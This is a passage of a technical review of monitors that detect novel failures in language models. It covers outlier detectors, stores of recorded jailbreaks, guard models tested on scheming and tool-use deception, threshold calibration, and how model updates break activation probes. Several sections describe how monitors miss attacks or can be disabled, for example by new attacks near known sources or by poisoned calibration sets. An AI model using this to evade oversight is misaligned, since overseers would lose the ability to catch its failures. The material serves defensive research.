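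The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test questions were hard and used 12 other Alice names and 12 Bob names, so even the normal test cases differed from the stored ones in both name and difficulty. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would therefore score no better than chance.

Johnston and colleagues used the models' activations to compute distances at each layer, then combined the results across layers. The table gives AUROCs for the local outlier factor (a neighbour-based score) and Mahalanobis distance on Llama. An asterisk marks tasks where fine-tuning failed to make the model answer the two groups of names differently.

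| Task | Local outlier factor, Mistral | Local outlier factor, Llama | Mahalanobis, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.491 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.583* | 0.517* |
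| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572* | 0.365* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.541 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.558* | 0.532* |
| Published average | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.741 |

The local outlier factor was nearly perfect on arithmetic but often close to chance elsewhere. The averages include the tasks with asterisks, although the paper says it excludes cases where the model learned no quirk. On the five tasks that both models learned, with both scores available, the average is 0.927 for Mistral and 0.798 for Llama. Llama is the more capable model, but two models are too few to show that greater capability makes quirks harder to detect.

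The poor results on science questions may partly reflect an accident in the data. More than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones "false", so every test case was unusual in a way unrelated to the quirk. Real deployments can change in similar ways, for instance when a new group of users starts asking different questions.

These experiments are also the best available evidence on how far MOOD's results apply to neighbour-based scores. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the local outlier factor and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97. The local outlier factor is not the same as plain distance to a neighbour, but the close agreement suggests that the representation matters more than the choice between these two scores.

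Johnston and colleagues also measured the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob vectors, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with science questions the main exception.

### Detecting the quirk or the name

A detector can achieve a high AUROC in these tests without detecting faulty reasoning. On modular addition, Mistral did not learn to answer the two groups of names differently, yet the local outlier factor still separated them almost perfectly. It must have responded to something other than the answers, perhaps the names themselves. An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, which also suggests that the detectors relied partly on names.

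The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule gave the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one. For the local outlier factor on Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.841 on questions where the two rules agreed and 0.807 where they disagreed. Flagging a correct answer could be useful if the model reached it by faulty reasoning, since the same reasoning may fail next time. But someone reviewing the alarms would find nothing wrong with the answer.

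Using features other than activations sometimes improved detection. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, Johnston and colleagues estimated how much replacing its output with its average would change the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They applied the local outlier factor to these estimates. With Mistral, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised the AUROC from 0.513 to 0.957. On sentiment, it lowered the AUROC from 0.658 to 0.432. Simply joining the two kinds of feature brought no overall improvement.

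Access to unlabelled test data helped more consistently. One detector finds the directions in which the new cases vary more than the stored ones, then gives extra weight to distance along the strongest of them. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, higher than the local outlier factor's on both. T3 benefits from its test batch in a similar way. Both methods need enough failures in the new data to form a pattern, so neither result shows that a detector would catch a failure the first time it occurs.

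## Comparing new behaviour with recorded failures

A detector that compares new behaviour with safe examples flags whatever is unfamiliar, which can include thousands of harmless conversations in a new language. Comparing with recorded failures mostly avoids that problem, because a harmless conversation in Swahili seldom resembles a recorded attack. However, this method can flag a novel failure only if it is close to a recorded one, so how often it succeeds depends on how similar failures are to one another.

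### The case for storing failures

Many new failures are probably variants of old ones. Someone who discovers that a model will answer a dangerous question written in a simple cipher is likely to try other ciphers, and comparing those attempts with a record of the first may be enough to detect them.

Developers can also block close copies of a new jailbreak within hours by adding a few examples to the store, without retraining anything. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on content moderation at Meta, calls this "semantic hotfixing".

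An alarm from a failure store also comes with the recorded failure that triggered it. A reviewer can compare the flagged conversation with, for example, a recorded phishing request and judge whether the two are really similar. This is less useful when the recorded failure is a hub, meaning that it lies close to many unrelated conversations, because a match with it gives the reviewer little information.

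In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Ho suggests that when a user reports a bad reply, developers could look up the stored inputs nearest to the one that produced it. This may reveal similar failures that nobody reported. Ho argues that developers could do this with vectors alone, without keeping private text.

### Whether similar inputs produce similar behaviour

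All of this assumes that inputs with similar representations lead to similar behaviour. Ho tested this with yes/no questions about a model's personality, such as whether it would say kindness to others is important. For each question, Ho used a text encoder to find the most similar other questions, then used the model's answers to those questions to predict its answer. The predictions correlated strongly with the real answers for models of many sizes.

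Some of the questions were close to paraphrases of each other, which might have explained the result, so Ho repeated the test without any neighbour whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.9. Correlations previously above 0.85 fell by only about 0.02, but those below 0.7 fell by about 0.10. With a limit of 0.8, the correlations fell by about 0.20. Similar inputs tend to produce similar answers, but the relationship weakens with distance.

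Ho then put "Hitler mode:" in front of every question. The average similarity to the nearest ordinary question dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.7, and for most models the ordinary answers became poor predictors. The worst errors were on traits that the prefix changed, such as agreeableness, where some correlations turned negative. Predictions stayed mostly accurate for traits it hardly affected.

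Accuracy recovered when Ho stored answers to other questions with the same prefix and compared activations from the model's earliest layer. This supports using a failure store to detect repeats of a known trick. It doesn't show that the store would detect a new trick, because the stored prompts contained the prefix that caused the behaviour. Before Ho stored those prompts, the only warning was the drop in similarity to ordinary questions, which is the signal a safe store uses.

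### Whether jailbreaks cluster together

Alanova and colleagues built their failure store on the premise that malicious prompts form a connected region, but plots in *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggest a more complicated arrangement. The paper uses PCA to plot Llama 3.1 8B's representations of seven jailbreak families in three dimensions, beside four sets of harmless prompts. The families differed in location and spread, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

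If the attack families really lie apart, examples of one do little to help detect another. If they overlap with harmless prompts, a wider radius around each stored attack would produce false alarms. But plots of this kind are weak evidence, especially of overlap. Projecting points onto two or three directions can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them, so points that coincide in the plot may be far apart in the full space, though groups that look separate in the plot are separate there too.

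A PCA plot can hide much of the distance between prompts. The plot shows the same share of the average squared distance as the share of variance in its directions, so if three directions hold 30% of the variance, a plot of them omits 70% of the average squared distance. A visible gap can also be too small to matter for a nearest-neighbour lookup. Two families might lie 2 units apart in the plot while members of the same family lie 30 units apart in the full space.

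Dang and colleagues caution that the plots do not show whether all the families share a safety-related direction in the original space. If they do, a linear probe could separate every family from harmless prompts even though the families are scattered, but a failure store might still miss a new family.

### Detectors with a retrieval library or a memory

Class-RAG retrieves examples from a library for a language model to use when it classifies a new input. The model makes the final decision, whereas a plain lookup relies on the nearest neighbour alone. A harmless question that resembles a recorded attack can therefore still pass if the model detects the difference between the two texts. Chen and colleagues point out that such differences are often extremely subtle, even for people. They report that Class-RAG classified content and resisted adversarial attacks better than the alternatives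 they tested, and that it improved as the library grew.

A larger library improves detection of known failures, but the improvement is hard to interpret for novel ones. A larger library may cover more kinds of failure, which would leave fewer novel cases in the test. Testing whether library size also helps with novel failures would require enlarging the library while excluding one kind of failure, then measuring recall on that kind.

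*JailDAM* (2025) describes a detector with an adaptive memory for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It requires no harmful training data and no access to the monitored model's internals, so a developer can use it without first recording any attacks. Feng and colleagues observe that researchers had not tested jailbreak detectors of this type on other failures, such as sycophancy and deception. Good results on unseen jailbreaks would not show that the approach also detects those failures.

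### Detecting an unknown attack source

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded failures to detect novelty directly. It defines an attack source as one jailbreak method applied to one model. Its detector, Persist-3, raises an alarm when no known source explains a run of recent prompts. A new case becomes suspect when it is far from the stored failures, just as it would if the stored examples were safe.

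Persist-3 can separate old attacks from new ones only if the prompts are already known to be attacks, and the method assumes that they are. Ordinary prompts would presumably also look unlike every known attack, so another monitor has to pick out the attacks first.

For each prompt, the detector works as follows:

1. Take the model's hidden representation before it replies, and reduce it with PCA to at most 32 numbers.
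2. For each known source $k$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $S_k(x)$ from that source's average.
3. Compare the result with the distances $R_{k,1},\dots,R_{k,n_k}$ of $n_k$ held-out prompts from the same source, which gives a p-value:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: R_{k,i}\ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k+1}.$$

4. Average $-\log p_k$ over the last 10 prompts, separately for each source, and keep the smallest average.
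5. Raise an alarm if this smallest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Suppose a source has 99 held-out prompts, and four of them are at least as far from its average as the new prompt. The p-value is $5/100=0.05$, and $-\log 0.05$ is about 3.0. If a prompt comes from the source, its p-value is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, so $-\log p$ averages about 1. The main experiment used a threshold of 2.556, which ten prompts reach if the geometric mean of their p-values is 0.078 or less.

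Taking the smallest average prevents false alarms on attacks from a single known source. If every prompt comes from source A, the evidence might average 1 against A and 4.5 against source B. There is no alarm because the prompts fit A. A false alarm can occur just after an attacker switches from A to B. When the last ten prompts contain five from each source, the evidence averages 2.75 against both, so neither fits the whole window. Once 12 prompts from B have arrived, those from A no longer affect the decision.

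### How many new sources it detected

Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods on four language models and two collections of harmful requests. In each of 330 runs, they omitted one source and set the thresholds using only the others. Each main test stream had 500 prompts from a known source followed by 500 from the omitted source.

Persist-3 had a detection rate of 0.458, compared with 0.648 for another detector, SR-DKW. SR-DKW uses the same p-values with a correction for limited calibration data, and accumulates evidence over the whole stream instead of the last dozen prompts. Neither detector raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. With only eleven methods, the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.335 to 0.627 for Persist-3 and from 0.490 to 0.793 for SR-DKW.

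These rates are proportions of streams, not prompts. Persist-3 missed more than half of the new sources even with 500 consecutive prompts in which to detect them.

A nearest-neighbour version used the average distance to the closest stored prompts of each source, without converting distances into p-values. On shorter streams, with 40 prompts after the switch, it detected 15.7% of new sources, compared with 46.6% for Persist-3. This may be partly because a single distance threshold has to work for both tightly packed and widely spread sources, while a p-value accounts for each source's spread. None of the thresholds tried worked for two versions that used raw Mahalanobis distances, which also suggests that leaving out p-values did more harm than the choice of distance.

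In another test, Qian and colleagues added the detectors to two existing monitors that judge prompts one at a time. They replayed recorded prompts, including 1,729 successful attacks, to Llama 2 7B.

| Existing monitor | Attacks blocked by it alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. If that review stops every attack, then for every 100 additional prompts sent for review, the detectors stopped five to eight more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

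### Novelty close to a known attack

The most informative result for novel failures is that, across the eleven attack methods Qian and colleagues left out, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the method's separation from the nearest known source. Separation here is the average evidence against the best-fitting source minus the threshold.

Some of that agreement is built in, because the same p-values and threshold determine both quantities. In practice, it still means that Persist-3 detects a new attack only to the extent that the attack's representation differs from *every* known source. A single close match is enough to prevent detection, even if the attack is far from the other sources and its method is original.

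Their guarantee gives a sense of the cost. Let $\Delta$ be the separation, $K$ the number of known sources, and $b$ the largest value that $-\log p_k$ can take for any source. The detector catches the new source with probability at least $1-\eta$ at a given moment if the window contains at least

$$W=\frac{b^2}{2\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{3K}{\eta}$$

prompts, all of them and the two before them from the new source. With ten known sources, 99 held-out prompts for each and $\eta=0.1$, that means 61 prompts for a separation of 1, but 968 for a separation of 0.25. The formula is pessimistic, and shorter windows can work in practice. If the separation is negative, however, a longer window only makes an alarm less likely.

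If a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector based on those p-values can tell them apart, however much data it has. This can happen when a new attack differs from known attacks only along directions that the PCA step discards. That step keeps the directions in which known attacks vary most. Raising the number of directions kept from 8 to 32 increased detection on the shorter streams from 35.3% to 46.7%, but raising it to 64 gave no further gain.

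An ordinary failure store does best on the attacks that Persist-3 misses, since a new attack close to a known source is also close to stored failures. Running both would cover attacks near the known sources and attacks far from all of them, but could miss some in between. The failure store's radius depends on how close harmless prompts come to the recorded attacks, whereas Persist-3's threshold depends on how much the known attacks vary. A new attack could therefore fall outside the store's radius without exceeding Persist-3's threshold.

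### Training on every failure but one

Recording enough kinds of failure might also let a monitor learn what failures have in common and recognise a kind it has never seen. Feng and colleagues tested this with guard models on the seven kinds of failure in MOOD.

They first trained seven guard models, each on the original training data plus one of the seven kinds of failure. For each kind, they then measured the share of conversations flagged by at least one of the six models trained on a *different* kind, which they call the union. Finally, they trained a single model on the other six kinds. Both approaches can benefit when two kinds are similar, but only the single model learns from all six together. If the single model outperformed the union, that would therefore suggest that diversity itself helps. The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B.

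| Failure left out of training | Original guard model | Union of six models | One model, all other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Tool-use deception, missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Tool-use deception, hidden calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
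| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Diversity clearly improved recall for scheming and hidden calls, but made little difference or lowered recall for the other kinds of failure. Scheming was the only kind for which the single model beat the union in all six language models tested. For controlling, the single model did worse than the union in all six. Recall on insecure code did not exceed about 10% for any version in any of the language models.

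The comparison somewhat favours the union of six models. Each has its own threshold with a 1% false positive rate, so together they could wrongly flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model flags 1%. The comparison therefore understates the single model's gains on scheming, and some of its small losses may not be real.

The experiment also supports the idea that new failures are often variants of old ones. Training on hidden calls alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, which accounts for the entire union. But which failures were related was not always predictable. Jailbreaks were more useful training data for recognising hidden calls (20.8%) than missing tools were (12.3%).

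A nearest-neighbour failure store could not reproduce the gain on scheming. When $k=1$, only the closest example counts, so a store with six kinds of failure flags exactly the cases that at least one of six separate stores with the same threshold would flag. Adding a kind of failure extends coverage only to behaviour similar to that kind, and the monitor learns nothing about what the six have in common. Retraining the encoder on the recorded failures might change that, but it would sacrifice the quick updates that made a store attractive.

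### Learning from a handful of failures

When a developer has only a few recorded failures, a probe can often use them better than a lookup because it is also trained on safe examples. In the earlier case of 4,096 independent coordinates, where a failure shifts one coordinate by five standard deviations, a failure store with 10,000 examples of that failure had an AUROC of only 0.57. A probe can instead use the average of the recorded failures minus the average of many safe cases as its weights. Averaging more failures reduces the random variation in the other coordinates, so the AUROC rises from about 0.61 with one recorded failure to 0.80 with ten and 0.985 with a hundred.

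The advantage shrinks if the records mix different kinds of failure. If the hundred examples came equally from ten kinds, each shifting a different coordinate, the average would contain only a tenth of each shift and the AUROC would fall to about 0.61. A separate probe for each kind would then do better, but none of them would help detect a failure that shifts some other coordinate.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested real probes under similar scarcity. They trained the probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or many more. The tasks were to recognise spam email, with 1,750 negative examples, and dishonest replies by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340. One of the probes resembles a lookup with two stored points, because it compares a new case's cosine similarity to the average positive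 example with its similarity to the average negative one.

The extra negative examples raised the five best probes' recall at a false positive rate of 1% by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty, and their AUROC by 0.045 and 0.055 respectively. Doubling the number of positive spam examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but using ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. The probes may have begun to detect the language model's style.

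The closest test of novelty applied the email probes to spam text messages. The extra negative examples had improved the probes on familiar spam, but they did not reliably help with this different kind, raising AUROC by 0.012 while lowering recall by 3.1 points. Tyagi and Heimersheim add that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and that detecting it successfully does not guarantee success on complex misalignment.

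### Clustering behaviour for people to judge

A failure store and a probe both need at least one recorded failure. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, start without any. They group changes in a model's behaviour, and people then decide whether a group is harmful.

Their example is OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They compared a version from before preference training with one from after it. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of replies, one accepted and one rejected. The method has four steps:

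1. Give both versions the same prompts and collect their replies.
2. Run both replies to each prompt through the earlier version, average the activations over each reply, and subtract the old reply's average from the new one's.
3. Do the same for the training pairs, subtracting the rejected reply's average from the accepted one's.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between every prompt's difference and every training pair's difference, then group prompts and pairs with similar patterns.

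Ordinary lookups compare activations that also reflect the prompt's topic. Because both replies answer the same prompt, the subtraction should cancel much of the topic's contribution and leave a difference that better reflects the change in behaviour.

Most of the groups described were harmless. In one, the later version had learned to put titles in bold, and in another it gave longer replies to short greetings. But one group contained harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. Some of these requests ended with a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The later version complied about 7% of the time when the instruction was included, but usually still refused without it. Standard safety tests had missed this because they present harmful requests on their own.

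In some training pairs from the same group, the accepted reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, which suggested that such pairs were the cause. To check, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs by their similarity to the harmful change and retrained the model without the top 30,000. The rate of harmful replies fell by 63%. When they instead kept those pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected replies, the rate fell by 78%.

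Clustering cannot replace a monitor that has to judge each conversation as it arrives. It requires two versions of the model and enough similar cases to form a visible group, so it could easily miss a failure that occurs only once. A person also has to recognise the harmful group among the harmless ones, and once someone does, the failure is on record. Xiao and Aranguri generated 150 prompts that trigger the behaviour and averaged their activation differences into a single direction to rank the training pairs. A developer could use the same prompts to start a failure store.

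## Thresholds, rare failures and model updates

A threshold set on a sample of safe conversations has to work on traffic in which failures are rare, and keep working as developers update the model. Under these conditions, even a monitor that ranks cases well can be unusable.

### What calibration guarantees

Suppose a designer has scores for $n$ safe conversations outside the store and wants a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$. In conformal calibration, the threshold is the $m$-th highest of these scores, where

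$$m=\lfloor \alpha\,(n+1)\rfloor ,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds it. With 1,000 conversations and $\alpha=0.01$, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The guarantee requires a new safe conversation to be exchangeable with the calibration ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 scores is equally probable. The new score then has a probability of 10 in 1,001 of being among the top ten, so the false positive rate is at most 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any vector length. With fewer than 99 conversations, $m$ is zero and no threshold meets the target.

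The 1% is an average over possible calibration samples. For one particular sample of 1,000, the actual rate usually lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A designer who wants 95% confidence that it is at most 1% has to use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest sample for which any threshold can offer such confidence:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

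where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With $\delta=0.05$, a 5% target needs 59 independent safe cases and a 1% target needs 299.

Exchangeability fails whenever safe traffic changes. The guarantee also applies only to safe traffic as a whole, so a monitor can meet a 1% target while flagging 20% of the safe conversations in a language that makes up 2% of traffic.

### When failures are rare

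If a share $\pi$ of conversations are failures and the monitor has recall $R$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are failures. The table starts with a recall of 45%, close to the average recall of the best monitor built on Gemma 2 9B in the MOOD benchmark.

| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
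|---|---|---|---|
| 45% recall, 1% false positives | 45 | 9,999 | 1 in 223 |
| 100% recall, 1% false positives | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| 45% recall, 0.1% false positives | 45 | 1,000 | 1 in 23 |
| 45% recall, 1% false positives, plus 20,000 unfamiliar safe conversations that all raise alarms | 45 | 29,799 | 1 in 663 |

At three minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 500 hours finding the 45 failures in the first row. Perfect recall would roughly double the share of alarms that are real, whereas cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten would raise it almost tenfold. But a stricter threshold lowers recall, so the same monitor would do worse than the third row shows. Calibrating the threshold to a 0.1% false positive rate requires at least 999 safe conversations, or 2,995 for 95% confidence.

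A second monitor could check the alarms before people do. If it caught 90% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe cases, reviewers would receive about 40 failures and 500 false alarms. This works only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two monitors that both flag unfamiliar wording would raise many of the same false alarms.

The last row shows the effect of harmless novelty. If 2% of a deployment's traffic looked as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations in MOOD, false alarms would triple with no increase in failures.

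### Adding reviewed cases to the safe store

After reviewers clear an unfamiliar conversation, the designer can add it to the safe store so that similar ones pass. If this cut the share of the 20,000 unfamiliar conversations that are flagged from 100% to 5%, false alarms would fall from 29,799 to about 10,800.

If a reviewer clears a failure by mistake, similar failures can pass too. In the two-dimensional example from the start, the safe store had a cut-off of 0.5 and flagged a novel failure at $(0,1)$. Suppose a reviewer mistakes this failure for harmless novelty and adds it to the store. Another failure of the same kind then arrives at $(-0.28, 0.96)$. Its nearest safe example is now 0.28 away instead of 1.14, so it passes. With $k=1$, every later failure within 0.5 of the misjudged one also passes.

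If reviewers misjudge one in ten of the 45 failures they see, four or five enter the store along with about 10,000 safe conversations. These failures are less than 0.05% of the additions, but each one raised an alarm because it was far from the safe examples. Adding it to the store can therefore stop the monitor from flagging similar conversations that it used to flag.

A larger $k$ gives some protection, but new kinds of harmless conversation then keep raising alarms for longer. Another precaution is to set aside some recorded failures and check, after each batch of additions, whether any have stopped raising alarms. This protects only against mistakes that affect known kinds of failure.

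A misjudged failure can do more damage among the calibration examples than in the store, because it changes the threshold for every conversation. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on probes trained to detect harmful prompts. They put ten harmful prompts, the ones the probe scored highest, among 1,000 calibration prompts and set the threshold for 1% false positives. This pushed the threshold above every safe prompt's score. The probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% with a clean calibration set.

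This was a deliberate attack, and ten failures chosen at random would usually do less harm. But conversations that raised an alarm have high scores by definition, so a designer who moves cleared alarms into the calibration set risks adding the most damaging kind of mistake. Even if every clearance is correct, cleared alarms are not a random sample of safe traffic, so adding them means the calibration set is no longer exchangeable with safe traffic.

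### Why an update makes stored vectors out of date

A lookup on a language model's own activations compares vectors that the same model produced. When developers update the model, the same text produces a different vector, but the store still contains the old ones. Turning a vector of length 1 through an angle $\theta$ moves it by $2\sin(\theta/2)$, so a turn of 30° moves it by 0.52. With a cut-off of 0.5, a new conversation identical to a stored one could then be too far from the stored vector to match.

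A store of safe examples would flag nearly everything, which developers would notice. But a store of recorded failures would stop matching even exact repeats, and developers could easily mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of attacks.

Movements this large do occur. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared four base models with distilled versions, which developers had trained further on reasoning written by a stronger model. The cosine between a prompt's activations in the two versions was 0.79 to 0.96, a distance of 0.28 to 0.65 after normalising. In versions trained further by reinforcement learning alone, the cosine was at least 0.9998, a distance of 0.02 or less, so a store might still work unchanged after such an update.

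A lookup that uses a separate text encoder avoids the problem as long as nobody updates the encoder. The lookup's threshold may still need rechecking, because an updated model may write its safe replies in a different style.

### A one-degree perturbation

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise toxic comments from a language model's last-token vectors, scaled to length 1. They then perturbed the vectors of the test comments to simulate a model update. A perturbation of size 0.02, which they describe as about one degree, cut the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed the failure.

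However, the one-degree figure does not fit their main formula, which adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. In 896 dimensions, the noise has a length of $0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.60$. It is nearly perpendicular to the original vector, so it turns that vector by about $\arctan 0.60\approx31°$. A one-degree turn would require a standard deviation of about 0.0006.

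Another version of the test adds one fixed vector, of length 0.02, to every vector. This turns each one by about one degree. But it adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, which leaves their order unchanged, and normalising afterwards changes the order only slightly. Sahoo and colleagues report that this version also brought the AUROC close to chance at its largest magnitude, which their formula does not explain.

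A turn of 31° is a realistic size, since the distilled models moved prompts by about 16° to 38°. But each comment moves in its own random direction, which is unrealistic. A real update changes the weights that process every prompt, so similar prompts tend to move together. In the distilled models and in chat versions of the same base models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. Yet probes trained on the base models had almost the same AUROC on the new versions, with changes between −0.011 and +0.027. Sahoo and colleagues also caution that their perturbations may not reflect real updates.

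Their experiment is better evidence about unstructured noise than about updates. Such noise would also degrade a lookup. If a case had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its nearest stored example, the noise would reduce the similarity to about 0.69 and raise the distance from 0.63 to 0.79.

### Frozen probes after real updates

Duan (2026) tested real updates more widely in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse, then updated two open models in up to twelve ways and applied the same probes without retraining them.

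Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, did little harm to the probes. Whichever type was used, AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, caused drops that large in 43% to 54% of tests. Performance fell most for probes that detect personal information and least for those that detect refusal. Small losses in AUROC could also come with larger losses in recall. For harmful requests, median AUROC fell by 0.024, while median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

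Duan recalculated the threshold for each updated model when measuring that recall, whereas Shire and Kim kept the old threshold, as a developer who overlooked the update would. They set thresholds for 1% false positives and tested 18 combinations of public model update and dataset. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten combinations and fell by at least half in one, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

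In the worst case, an update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. In a million conversations, that means about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A later Mistral update instead lowered recall from 74% to 37%.

AUROC can miss such changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose safe scores follow a standard normal distribution, so the threshold for 1% false positives is 2.33. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, safe and unsafe alike, the order stays the same but 15% of safe cases now exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the safe scores accounted for most of the shifts they measured.

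The two studies differ on how often ranking fails. Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models lost a median of about 0.009 in AUROC, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA tests. The studies used different models, datasets and training tasks, and nobody has isolated the cause of the difference.

### Repairing the ranking or the threshold

When an old probe no longer ranks examples well after a model update, the new activations usually still contain the information it needs. Duan recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC by retraining probes on the updated models' activations. Another repair, realignment, takes less work and needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the criterion was lenient, since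 a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the total above 0.70.

Realignment does not reliably repair the threshold. When Shire and Kim realigned with a regression map, the false positive rate stayed off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases they scored. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it stayed that far off in 13 of 27.

Recalculating the threshold worked better. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored safe prompts through each updated model and set a new threshold from their scores. In the nine cases they tested, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. However, recalculating the threshold doesn't restore lost recall. In the worst Mistral case, recall was 35% at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

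The same stored prompts can show whether a repair is necessary. Comparing the number that exceeded the old threshold before and after the update detected 94% of the harmful shifts across all layers tested, while a rule based on large drops in AUROC detected 2%.

### Re-encoding the store

These results likely overstate how well a nearest-neighbour lookup would work if it kept its old vectors after a model update. An update can move a prompt's vector a long way without changing a linear probe's score, but movement in any direction can change a nearest-neighbour distance.

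The outlook is better if the developer re-encodes the stored examples with the updated model. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested a related method in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They described each case by its angular distances to several hundred fixed examples, called anchors, and trained a probe on those distances. To use the probe with another model, they encoded the anchors and new cases with that model and left the probe unchanged.

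On average, the probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance when moved to a different model. AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on prompts from BeaverTails and from 0.875 to 0.836 on Toxic-chat. It fell further, from 0.891 to 0.725, for predicting correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes also held up better than ordinary ones when the same model was updated. Much of the pattern of distances between examples therefore seems to carry over, even between separately trained models. A plain nearest-neighbour lookup may not carry over as well, because it uses only the smallest of these distances.

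Re-encoding a store involves more than replacing its vectors:

1. Keep the full text of every stored and calibration conversation, including the format in which the model received it.
2. Run all of these conversations through the updated model. A store of 100,000 conversations averaging 2,000 tokens requires processing 200 million tokens.
3. Recompute anything derived from the old vectors, such as a covariance matrix or PCA directions.
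4. Set a new threshold from the calibration conversations, and check recall on recorded failures outside the store.

A developer who kept only the vectors to protect users' privacy, as Ho suggested, could not do this. Realignment would then be the main alternative, if the old model is still available to process other prompts for fitting the map.

Keeping the text still leaves a problem, because the old model wrote the stored replies. If the updated model answers the same requests in a different style, its safe conversations may lie far from the re-encoded examples. The developer should therefore set the threshold using reviewed conversations with the updated model as soon as there are enough of them.

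### Alarm policies for agents

A monitor may check every step of an agent's task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe ten-step task is $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$. If the checks aren't independent, that chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A false positive rate measured on single steps therefore doesn't determine how often the monitor interrupts safe tasks.

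Gao's remedy is to decide first what counts as one case, such as a whole task, and give each case the highest score of any check within it. The designer then calibrates the threshold on the scores of safe cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) similarly measures false alarms over whole sequences when monitoring mathematical reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Gao also requires the designer to specify in advance what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations, and what burden an alarm imposes.

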